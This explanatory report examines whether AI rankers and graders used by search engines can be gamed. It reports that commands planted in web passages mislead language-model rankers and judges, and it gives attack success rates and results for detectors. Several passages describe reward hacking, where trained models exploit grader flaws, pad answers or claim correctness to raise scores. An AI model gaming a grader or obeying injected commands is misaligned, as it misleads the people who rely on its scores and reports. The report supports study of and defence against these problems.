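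The researchers then put commands into every irrelevant passage among the top 100 for each query. The average quality of the models' rankings fell from 0.66 to 0.29, below the 0.51 scored by the word-matching formula that had selected the passages. But an attacker would need to know which results were irrelevant and be able to edit all of them. Yin and colleagues call these conditions "often unlikely to occur in practice", and a publisher can usually edit only its own pages.

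The success rates in the table are closer to that situation, because only one passage in each trial contained a command. But the passages averaged only about 56 words. Attacks tended to succeed less often on collections with longer documents, where the command was a smaller part of the text. They would probably succeed less often on the 300-word kettle page too, though nobody in this study tested pages from a live search engine.

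### How much the grading instructions matter

Li and colleagues tested how much a grader's instructions affect its resistance to being misled. They asked four small models to choose the better of a good translation and a deliberately bad one, using three published sets of instructions (Vanilla, Arena-Hard and Google Vertex) and a set of their own. The table shows how often the models failed to choose the good translation when the bad one contained text imitating the end of a completed grading task. The figures may include ordinary mistakes unrelated to the attack.

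| Grader | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 13% | 3% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5% | 39% | 28% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 96% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 0% | 73% | 2% |

No published set of instructions was safest for every model. The Arena-Hard instructions protected Llama completely but gave Mistral almost no protection. An engineer who changes the grading model can't assume the same instructions will protect the new one.

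The researchers wrote their own set by changing one component at a time, such as the list of criteria or the request for an explanation, and keeping the changes that reduced successful attacks. The new set tells the model to produce its own translation before judging the others. The paper describes it as consistently better than the published sets. It greatly improved Mistral's results, but OpenChat did worse with it than with any published set, even though the researchers had used OpenChat and this same attack to develop it.

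Graders may be harder to mislead when they are given a correct answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5-72B to grade pupils' answers to science questions, giving it marking guidelines and a reference answer for each question. When they replaced the pupils' answers with empty phrases, claims that the answer was good, or commands to award a pass, the model rejected more than 90% of the replacements.

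This test was easier than the one a search engine's grader would face. The attack text replaced the whole answer, leaving no plausible content to reward, and the grader had a reference answer, which a search engine doesn't have for every query. The grader was also sensitive to changes meant to be harmless. Replacing words with synonyms hurt its accuracy more than any other change the researchers tried, though some of the replacements altered the meaning.

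Another approach is to ask a model whether two texts drew on the same source, rather than which text is better. Robertson and Koyejo (2025) tested this in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. They reasoned that distorting a text can only reduce the information it shares with an honest account of that source. They measured how well each method separated faithful from problematic text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under attack, quality graders scored between 0.54 and 0.67, while the source question scored above 0.70.

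The improvement is modest and would be hard to reproduce in web search. The method needs two accounts of one source, and the researchers acknowledge that its guarantee can fail if someone adds useless material that the texts share. Web pages that copy each other would contain a lot of such material.

### Machine-written text

Rankers and graders may rate machine-written prose more highly regardless of what it says, which would give a further advantage to publishers who use language models to write pages. Robertson and Koyejo cite earlier work showing that model-based evaluations can be biased, especially when the grader shares a design or training data with the model whose text it grades.

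Other results are evidence against a strong general preference for model-written text. In Bigdeli and colleagues' health experiment, using a language model to reword existing harmful documents often lowered their rank, whereas a general preference for a model's style should have raised it.

In the translation tests, OpenChat graded bad translations that it had written itself. Even when these contained attacks, it usually chose the good translation instead. That rules out a preference for its own writing strong enough to outweigh obvious faults, but not a slight preference between two good texts. To measure a slight preference, researchers would need to have a model reword human pages without changing their content, then compare the scores of the two versions.

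### Whether stronger models help

Stronger models have become better at telling a passage that answers a query from one that only contains its words, most clearly between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The improvement is not steady across all newer models, since adding a query phrase in English still raised Qwen3-32B's false positives to 38%. Errors may also be shifting from false positives to false negatives. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, found that some models were too ready to call a document relevant, while larger and more modern ones were too reluctant.

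The researchers also asked models to mark the useful parts of Wikipedia articles that people had already marked. The models often chose different parts than the people had, and had particular trouble when only a small part of a long article was useful. A strict grader of this kind might resist padding but underrate an honest page like the one about kettles, which gives the method after the passage about the grandmother.

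Using a stronger model has helped less against commands. In the ranking experiments, larger models were more likely to follow commands, but this doesn't always hold. Li and colleagues tested JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading, and their attacks succeeded 77% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version and 62% on the 13-billion-parameter version. Yin and colleagues also point out that the larger of two Llama models was more robust in a small web-search test in the original ranking study.

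RobustJudge includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. Attacks succeeded against it 83% of the time on average, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 92% for GPT-OSS-120B. These figures need care, because the researchers counted any positive value of an adjusted score as a success:

adjusted change = (change in grade ÷ 10) − change in measured quality

The grades run up to 10, and a separate automatic measure estimates answer quality. Suppose an attack leaves a grade of 4 unchanged but adds text that lowers the measured quality from 0.50 to 0.45. The adjusted change is 0.05, so the attack still counts as a success. GPT-5's average adjusted change was 0.12, about half that of GPT-OSS-120B, so the attacks affected GPT-5 less than its success rate suggests. Small changes can still matter when a page is just below a threshold, as the second kettle page was at 0.48.

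None of these studies reports results for a frontier model released in 2026, so they don't show whether such models still follow commands hidden in a page or give higher grades to plausible filler. The tests of GPT-5 mainly used injected commands and other attacks on graders of AI-written answers, so they are poor evidence of how it would grade a padded web page.

Even if the newest models resist all of this, a search engine may not use them for every page. At mid-2024 prices, grading the passages in Alaofi and colleagues' study with the basic instructions cost $29.49 with GPT-4 and $2.63 with the larger Llama 3 model. Grading a billion passages would cost about $7 million with GPT-4 and $620,000 with Llama 3. These prices are out of date, but a company with billions of pages to grade still has a reason to choose a cheaper model. If it did, the strongest model's results would be a poor guide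 to how easily publishers could mislead the company's grader.

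## How well gamed pages can be detected one at a time

When a page misleads a ranker or a grader, the search engine may still catch it by running a separate detector on the page's text. The sceptics expect this to fail because they think a fluently edited page looks much like any other good page. In tests, some detectors have caught nearly every gamed page and others almost none, depending largely on whether the detector had already learned from the same kind of attack.

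The clearest evidence on detecting gamed pages one at a time is a benchmark from *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023). They took MS MARCO passages that the MiniLM ranker had placed below 50th and altered them with three attacks. PRADA swaps words for near-synonyms, PAT adds a few tokens at the start, and IDEM inserts a sentence. They kept only the altered passages that MiniLM ranked higher than the originals. This left about 144,000 altered passages for training detectors and 10,065 for testing, each paired with its original. Half of the test passages were therefore unaltered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

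### Keyword and repetition statistics

The oldest detectors count words. The one in the benchmark uses TF-IDF to estimate how likely a passage is to be keyword spam. It caught 69% of IDEM's passages, probably because IDEM's sentences repeat words from the query. But it caught only 26% of PRADA's and wrongly flagged 28% of the original passages. Its overall accuracy was 59%.

Counting words has done no better in newer tests. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) studied generative engine optimisation, editing pages so that AI-written search answers will cite them. One of their detectors used only the frequency of a page's most common keyword, and it labelled every page as optimised.

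These methods still work on the stuffed kettle page but fail on the fluently edited one, which repeats nothing unusually often.

### Perplexity and grammar

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(word | the words before it))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/40, the perplexity would be 40. A detector flags texts whose perplexity is above some threshold, on the theory that attacks leave garbled text.

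The table shows why this catches some attacks and not others. In the paper that introduced IDEM, Chen and colleagues measured average perplexity, checked the grammar of 100 texts per attack with Grammarly, and asked computer science students whether texts looked normal or tampered with. The last column comes from the later benchmark, where the detector's threshold was 44.

| Text | Average perplexity | Grammarly quality score | Judged normal by people | Flagged by the perplexity detector |
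|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37 | 59 | 69% | 27% |
| Query placed first | 45 | 49 | 36% | Not tested |
| PRADA | 94 | 22 | 45% | 76% |
| Brittle-BERT | 108 | 41 | 50% | Not tested |
| PAT | 51 | 52 | 55% | 45% |
| IDEM | 36 | 57 | 64% | 28% |

IDEM adds sentences written by a language model, and its passages were on average slightly more predictable than the originals, so the detector flagged them about as often as honest text. The students did little better, though they saw only 32 texts of each kind. They noticed the manipulation most often when the query had simply been pasted at the start, which raises perplexity only a little.

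A short garbled string can also go unnoticed in a long page, because the score is averaged over the whole text. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by scoring the text in windows of ten tokens and using the worst score. The filter still caught only 3% to 5% of fluent attacks on a language-model ranker. It caught only 22% of a collection of optimised strings from earlier research, partly because the threshold came from a different set of texts.

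The benchmark's grammar detector, a classifier trained to recognise unacceptable sentences, was more reliable. It caught about 86% of PRADA's and PAT's passages and 45% of IDEM's. Its overall accuracy stayed near 73% whichever attack the researchers used to set its threshold, because it had not learned from any of the attacks. But it flagged about a quarter of the original passages, far too many for a search engine to act on.

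### Classifiers trained on known attacks

An engine that has examples of an attack can train a classifier to tell altered pages from originals. Chen and colleagues did this with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The table shows the results for the version of RoBERTa that took only the passage as input, without the query.

| Attacks in the training data | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Originals wrongly flagged |
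|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 1.6% |
| PRADA only | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| PAT only | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| IDEM only | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% | 2.6% |

With all three attacks in its training data, the classifier was right 98% of the time. When trained on PRADA alone, it caught no IDEM passages. The best result on an unfamiliar attack came from a version of BERT that also took the query as input. After training on IDEM, it caught 46% of PAT's passages, perhaps because both attacks add text instead of replacing it.

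Each of these single-attack detectors was trained on only one way of gaming a ranker. The researchers did not train a detector on two attacks and test it on the third. A detector trained on dozens of attacks might detect a new one more often, but an attacker needs only one method that is missing from the training data.

Giving the classifier the query raised its accuracy to 99.4% but made it worse at filtering search results. The researchers ran the detectors on the 1,000 candidate passages for each query, at most three of which were altered, and removed every passage the detectors flagged. They then measured the mean reciprocal rank, which scores a query 1 if its first relevant passage ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, and so on, with a score of 0 if it ranks below tenth.

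The attacks lowered this score from 0.392 to 0.360. When RoBERTa was given only the passages, removing the ones it flagged raised the score to 0.384. When it was also given the query, removing the flagged passages lowered the score to 0.345, which is worse than leaving the altered passages in. The detector had apparently learned to flag passages that closely matched the query, so it removed relevant ones. Filtering with the perplexity detector lowered the score to 0.273, and filtering with the keyword detector lowered it to 0.122. These results support the sceptics' point that the features that raise a page's score are also features of good pages.

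### Scoring a page again after changing it

Another test is to delete or reword parts of a page and see how its score changes. If the score depends on a few planted phrases, it should drop sharply without them. For example, deleting the twenty phrases from the stuffed kettle page would lower its TF-IDF score from 1.15 back to 0.23.

A fluently edited page is harder to detect with a deletion test, because no single edit accounts for its score. The test can also flag honest pages. If someone searches for how long to soak a kettle and a page answers in one sentence, deleting that sentence should sharply lower the page's score.

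Yu and colleagues tried rewording or shortening every page, rather than using these methods to detect gamed ones. They tested this on 105 attacks that had moved a product listing into the top three of ten ranked by a language model. Having another model paraphrase all ten listings before the ranking stopped 98 of the attacks, and cutting every listing to 500 characters stopped 104. But paraphrasing also pushed 4.0% of honest listings out of the top three, and shortening pushed out 4.5%.

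In another of their tests, 44 listings had reached the top three after harmless changes of style, such as simpler wording. Paraphrasing pushed 30 of them back out. A change in ranking after rewording is poor evidence that a page was gamed, because honest writing also affects rankings.

### What the detectors of 2026 add

Chu and colleagues built a much more varied test than the 2023 benchmark. They began with 400 human-written web pages from before October 2022. Language models polished a copy of each page and wrote another version from a summary of the original, bringing the total to 1,200 unoptimised pages. The researchers then made 2,000 optimised pages using eight families of methods, including one in which human annotators did the editing. The detectors received only the finished page as input.

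Simple classifiers did fairly well overall. One based on the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85% accuracy, compared with 63% for labelling every page as optimised. It caught 91% of the pages with blatant ranking-oriented changes but only 42% of the lightly edited ones. Two recent language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were given a description of the task but no training examples. Both caught 99% of the blatant pages but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of the pages that people had optimised.

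The researchers then trained a detector on pairs of pages. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, the training added two others:

penalty for an optimised copy = max(0, 2 − (score of copy − score of original))

penalty for a polished copy = |score of copy − score of original|

If the original page scores −1 and its optimised copy scores 0.5, the gap of 1.5 gives the detector a training penalty of 0.5. If a copy that was only polished scores −0.6, the gap of 0.4 gives a penalty of 0.4. The detector therefore learns to respond to optimisation and ignore ordinary polishing. Accuracy rose from 84% to 93%. In a version that also identified the optimisation method, the share of human-optimised pages identified correctly rose from 33% to 76%.

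This is progress on detecting subtle edits. But the training and test pages used the same eight families of methods, so the study doesn't show how well the detector would work on a new family, and the 2023 detectors failed on new ones.

To avoid depending on known attacks, Yu and colleagues looked for something that effective attacks might have in common. Their detector uses a language model to score each text for five kinds of persuasion, such as stacked endorsements, attacks on competitors and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. It caught 90% of attacks written as reasoning and 96% of those written as customer reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. One of the researchers works at TopCited.ai, a company that uses the system.

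It did much worse on web pages, catching 50% and 77% of the two kinds of attack. It also missed nearly all attacks that raised a text's apparent relevance without arguing for it. It flagged 3% of texts with invented statistics, 2% of those stuffed with keywords, and one of 120 that listed every imaginable user of the product. These three attacks are closer to what the owner of the second kettle page did. The study used the same model, the now-old GPT-4o mini, to write the attacks, rank the texts and detect the attacks, which may have made detection easier.

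Attackers have improved as well. When Bigdeli and colleagues altered passages with CRAFT, their trained attack model, a spam detector flagged the altered passages about as often as the originals. The defence paper *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which AI search engines removed traditional spam at the retrieval stage, but manipulation aimed at the model that writes the answer still worked.

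### Why detection may be no easier than judging correctly

Research on images suggests that detecting whether someone has tampered with a page may not be easier than scoring the page correctly. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier give the wrong answer, such as a photograph with tiny changes to its pixels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten proposed detectors and found that attackers could get past them.

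Tramèr (2021) gave a mathematical reason for caution in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Suppose a detector classifies the unaltered input correctly without flagging it, and either flags or correctly classifies the input after any change up to size ε. Tramèr proved that such a detector can be used to build a classifier that is correct for every change up to size ε/2, with no option to flag anything.

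An attacker changes an input x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The classifier runs the detector on x̂ and uses its answer if the detector doesn't flag it. Otherwise, the classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. It is sure to find one, because x itself is within that distance. Whatever it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it must be correct.

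The classifier in the theorem needs no more training examples than the detector did, but its search is usually too large to run in practice. Replacing ten words of a 300-word page from a vocabulary of 50,000 gives roughly 10^65 possible pages. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still a useful check, because nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust through more computation alone. He applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of a given size. This implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, where the best known classifier managed 30%.

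The theorem applies only partly to text, because it needs a measure of distance in which the direct route between two texts is never longer than a route through a third. The number of words inserted, deleted or replaced is such a measure, so a detector that was reliable against any 20-word edit would imply a classifier that was reliable against any 10-word edit. A limit such as "one block of added text" does not meet the requirement, because two such changes can leave two separate blocks. Tramèr notes the same problem with stickers placed on images.

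A bigger difference is that the theorem assumes the right answer stays the same for any change within the limit. Changing a few pixels doesn't turn a cat into a dog, but adding ten words can give a kettle page the soaking time it lacked and make it better. Publishers can also make larger edits or write an entirely new page. Finally, the theorem covers a detector that sees only the altered input, while a search engine may have an earlier copy of the page and information about its site.

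The theorem therefore doesn't prove that gamed pages are undetectable, but Tramèr's explanation for the inflated claims applies directly to text. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, not against attackers who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. The 2023 benchmark also used fixed attacks. Yu and colleagues tried some evasive variants, but acknowledge that they did not fully test their detector against an attacker who knows how it works.

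### Machine-written pages and gamed pages

Detecting machine-written text is different from detecting gaming. A plumber may use a language model to write an accurate page about opening hours and prices, and a person may pad a page by hand to raise its score. In the study of optimised pages, Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, identified optimised pages with 84% accuracy. But the published results imply that it also flagged about 81% of the machine-written pages that nobody had optimised, compared with 4% of the human-written ones.

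Measuring machine-written text is still useful. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) measures it for whole sites. It takes 15 pages from each site, removes menus and other repeated text, and scores each page with Binoculars, an open detector of machine-written text. A simple classifier then uses the spread of the 15 scores to predict whether most of the site's text is machine-written.

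The system missed about 15% of machine-written test sites when it used one page per site, but only 1.5% when it combined 15 pages. With 15 pages, it wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites as machine-written. It labelled fewer than 1% of sites as machine-written when people had written the text and a language model had only polished it.

The researchers applied the system to about 117,000 sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The machine-written share rose from 2.0% among sites that first appeared in their sample in late 2022 to 25.0% in early 2025, and was 20.9% in early 2026. They also sent 10,000 how-to queries to Bing in 2025, and 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine-written. Bing ranked these sites about as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

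The recent dip may be due more to the detector missing sites than to a change in the web. In September 2026 the researchers made 67 new sites with a commercial site builder, and their system detected none of them. It also missed every site they made with several newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram identified all the machine-written pages in a small follow-up test, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

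The researchers call their figures lower bounds for this reason. The figures also cover only sites with enough English prose, a requirement that excluded most of the sites in the original samples. They show that machine-written sites have become common and that Bing did not noticeably demote them, but not how many of these sites gamed a score, because nobody measured whether readers found the pages less useful than their rank implied.

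### When gamed pages are rare

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags if gamed pages are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of gamed pages and wrongly flags 1% of other pages. If 1 page in 100 is gamed, 100,000 pages include 1,000 gamed pages, and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 990 of the other 99,000 pages. So only 950 of the 1,940 flagged pages, or about 49%, are gamed.

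If 1 page in 1,000 is gamed, it catches 95 gamed pages and flags 999 honest ones, so about 9% of its flags are right. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (catch rate × share gamed) / (catch rate × share gamed + false-positive rate × share honest)

| Share of pages that are gamed | Flags that are right, if 1% of honest pages are flagged | Flags that are right, if 0.1% are flagged |
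|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% |

This problem doesn't show up in the benchmarks because half or more of their test pages are gamed. When only 9% of flagged pages are gamed, the flags can still help an engine choose pages for human review, but automatic penalties would mostly hit honest publishers. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, requiring both to flag a page would leave about 90 gamed pages and 10 honest ones in the 1-in-1,000 case. But if both had learned from similar examples, they might flag many of the same honest pages.

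The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common gaming is. Chu and colleagues ran their improved detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Google's Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9% of them. Their test results imply that the detector wrongly flagged 14 of 120 machine-written pages and 2 of 240 human-written pages, or 4.4% overall, and caught about 92% of optimised pages. If the unoptimised live pages had the same mix of machine and human writing, only about 5% of all the live pages would be optimised, and almost half of the flags would be wrong.

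The flagged share also rose from 7.0% of pages last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those last modified in 2026. Some of this rise could come from honest machine-written pages, which the detector flags much more often. The researchers present the figures as estimates because they could not confirm which live pages had been optimised.

### Audits of random samples

People are too slow to check every page, but they can check a random sample and estimate how common gaming is across the index. If assessors examine 2,000 random pages and find that 40 are gamed, the estimate is 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. At ten minutes a page, the work takes about 333 hours, whether the index holds a million pages or a billion. The audit leaves nearly all the gamed pages in place, but repeating it can show whether gaming is growing.

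Checking pages one at a time works only if the assessors can recognise gaming. In the IDEM experiment, students judged 31% of the original passages and 36% of IDEM's passages to be tampered with. An audit based on such judgements would give a gaming rate of over 30% even if no pages had been gamed.

A better audit would ask assessors how useful each page is, without telling them its score or history, so nobody would have to prove that any particular page is gamed. Suppose a search engine takes 400 pages that recently rose to a score of 0.53 after an edit, and 400 similar, unedited pages that have scored 0.53 for years. If assessors find 60% of the edited pages poor and 47% of the others, the gap of 13 percentage points, give or take 7, means the judge is overrating edited pages.

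Assessors often disagree about individual pages, but if they make the same kinds of mistakes in both groups, those mistakes tend to shrink the gap between the groups rather than create one. The comparison can't separate deliberate gaming from edits that happened to raise the judge's score, and it requires old copies of the pages and their scores, which usually only the search engine has.

### What would settle the dispute

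Earlier studies tested manipulation methods separately, so they could not show which ones work, against which rankers, and at what risk of detection. *GEO-Bench* (2026) compares the methods on a common benchmark and reports that their order by strength is stable across language-model rankers. Gaming may leave traces that a publisher can remove only by giving up most of the gain in rank. Whether it does is disputed, and the answer depends on how a method's strength relates to its risk of detection.

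Some evidence supports this. The attacks in the persuasion study were much longer than honest product descriptions, so a simple length check caught most of them. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, the check became useless, but the share of attacked listings that reached the top three also fell, from 51% to between 17.5% and 19%. IDEM is evidence against it, since its passages had normal perplexity and most still reached the top ten. However, a classifier trained on IDEM passages caught 94% of them.

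A decisive test would give attackers full access to the detectors and let them revise their pages until the detectors flagged them no more often than honest pages. The honest pages should include machine-written pages and pages with real improvements, and assessors would check that the attackers' edits had not helped readers. If the revised pages lost most of their gain in rank, the test would show that effective gaming leaves traces a detector can use. If they kept it, the sceptics would be right that page-level detection fails against a determined publisher, and the search engine would have to rely on audits and on evidence from outside the page.

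## What happens to a quality score when publishers optimise for it

A publisher whose edits get past the detectors can keep revising its pages for a higher score. How much of the increase reflects better quality depends on what the publisher varies and what kinds of errors the judge makes. Supporters of learned judges expect the pages to improve as their scores rise, because the judges were trained on good pages, while sceptics expect only the scores to improve.

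### Keeping the best of a hundred drafts

Suppose a publisher writes 100 drafts of a page and publishes the one with the highest score. Each draft's score is its true quality plus the judge's error. Assume that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the published draft's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

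Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this gain is real:

quality gain = score gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is one half, so quality rises by about 1.8. A publisher who could see true quality and picked the best draft would gain 2.5. Selecting by score therefore improves the page considerably, but the score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. In this model, more drafts raise both the score and true quality, and quality never falls.

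Now suppose the publisher only rewords the same facts, so that the variance of quality across drafts is 0.04 instead of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 drafts then gains about 2.6 in score but only 0.1 in quality. Publishers have a reason to produce such drafts when rewording costs less than research.

### When a few errors are enormous

A normal distribution almost never produces an extreme error. A heavy-tailed distribution does so more often, because the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose that chance is 1/x² for any x above 1. The largest error is then typically around 10 among 100 drafts and around 100 among 10,000. The highest-quality draft of 10,000 is only about 3.9 better than average, so the error almost always determines which draft scores highest.

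| Drafts | Score gain, normal errors | Quality gain, normal errors | Quality gain, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | About 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | About 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | About 0.03 |

When the quality score has heavy-tailed errors, a publisher who writes more drafts ends up with a worse page than one who writes fewer, though still no worse than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of everything that scores above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead rises without limit.

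They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, which are learned judges of chatbot answers. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. A search for strings that would score unusually well found none more than about 1.9 points above the average for the language model's texts. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, but random sampling can easily miss a rare quirk, and neither judge was scoring web pages. The researchers also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

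A classifier's score between 0 and 1 can't have a heavy tail, but many texts can reach the maximum. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a language model trained to satisfy a grader's checklist. At one point in training, all eight of the model's answers got full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the score no longer distinguished between those answers.

### The curve that rises and then falls

In the model with normal errors, quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that it can also fall as the score rises. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare 100,000 pairs of answers instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model's answers for a smaller reward model's score and tracked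 the large reward model's score, which they called the gold reward.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n selection is the procedure the publisher used above. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the writing model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under both methods the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. The researchers fitted a curve to each:

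best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original ones. The divergence is the average logarithm of how much more likely the optimised answers are under the new process than under the old one. For best-of-n selection, it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the judge and the method. A larger α makes the initial gain faster, and a larger β makes the decline earlier and steeper.

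For example, with the invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n selection peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 (about 1,400 drafts) and falls to 1.16 at 60,000 drafts. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the judge's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, the judge may learn that longer is always better and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. The kettle page's owner could likewise keep raising the page's score by adding background that no longer helps readers. Larger judges and more training data delay the decline. A larger writing model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, though one might expect it to exploit the judge faster.

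These results are dated, since the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the gold reward was itself a model's score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted training methods without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of this research, warns against fitting one universal law to studies with different tasks and measures. Values of α and β from chatbot experiments are therefore not a sound basis for predicting how many drafts a publisher can test against a quality score before the page gets worse.

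### Optimising for a language-model grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions. A grader marked each answer against a checklist written for that question, and the training raised the mark. The grader was the fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same checklists.

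With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply, but the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. All three panel members rejected 39% of the model's newly earned checklist credits early in the medical run and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving when training ended.

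This is good evidence that a better grader allows more useful optimisation, though the researchers ran each configuration only once. But the panel preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong medical grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the checklist, and preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklists' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid.

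A search engine whose grader rewards coverage would give publishers a similar incentive to pad their pages. UMBRELA's instructions protect somewhat against this, because an answer buried in extraneous material gets a 2 instead of a 3.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a grader to see which ones a model would exploit first. The grader added half a point whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. On one set of tasks, the model began exploiting the bonus for words at training step 116, for format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478.

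The order in which the model found the flaws matched how often each favoured feature had accompanied good answers early in training. Answers containing the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, and answers containing self-praise were less likely. As the model learns to write good answers, it also produces more of the features that accompany them, so it finds the bonus for those features sooner. The pattern is only suggestive, because there were just six successful runs and the model never found the flaw in two other settings. If it holds for web pages, publishers will first discover the errors that reward features common on honest pages, which are the hardest for a search engine to penalise without harming those pages too.

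An optimiser can find a grader's flaws without being told about them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that an automatic optimiser discovered a grader's sensitivity to keywords because copying the grader's phrasing raised the score more easily than doing the task precisely. In *OPD Before RL*, answers produced after training claimed to be correct and earned an average of 0.83. The average fell to 0.42 when a grader instructed to ignore such claims marked them again. Most of the larger graders in Alaofi and colleagues' study had resisted a claim of relevance that the researchers wrote, but passing a test with one fixed phrase doesn't show how a grader will fare against a model trained to raise its score.

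### Errors that several graders share

Requiring several graders to agree may not protect a search engine from these problems. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model generated answers, judged them without seeing the solutions, and learned to produce more answers like those it had accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

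Graders that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models unanimously accepted 44% of the wrong answers written before the training and 55% of those written after it. Zhou argues that all these graders were scoring how plausible an answer looked, so they all accepted more wrong answers once those answers looked more plausible. This supports the sceptics' argument that a checker built like the judge may share its errors.

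Zhou had made the task artificially hard by preventing the model from writing out its reasoning. When the model could write it out, it got most problems right, so there was much less to exploit. The share of answers accepted can exceed the share that are correct by at most the share that are wrong, so a writer who is right 90% of the time can inflate the acceptance rate by at most 10 points.

When the grader had to give its own answer before judging another, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers instead of 71.9%. For a query such as how long to soak a kettle, a search engine could have the grader write down a time before it reads the page. This would be less useful for questions without a short correct answer, and the grader would reject good pages whenever its own answer was wrong.

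### What carries over to web pages

In all of these experiments, the optimiser can make thousands of attempts and receives the judge's score for each one. Publishers get far less feedback from a live engine, so over-optimisation would be much slower there.

Scoring drafts with a copy of the judge is faster. Suppose the copy shares half of its error variance with the engine's judge. The best of 100 drafts then gains 3.5 on the copy, 2.7 on the engine's judge and 1.8 in quality. The publisher gets a page of the same quality as before, but less of the page's gain on the engine is spurious, because errors that only the copy makes don't raise its score there.

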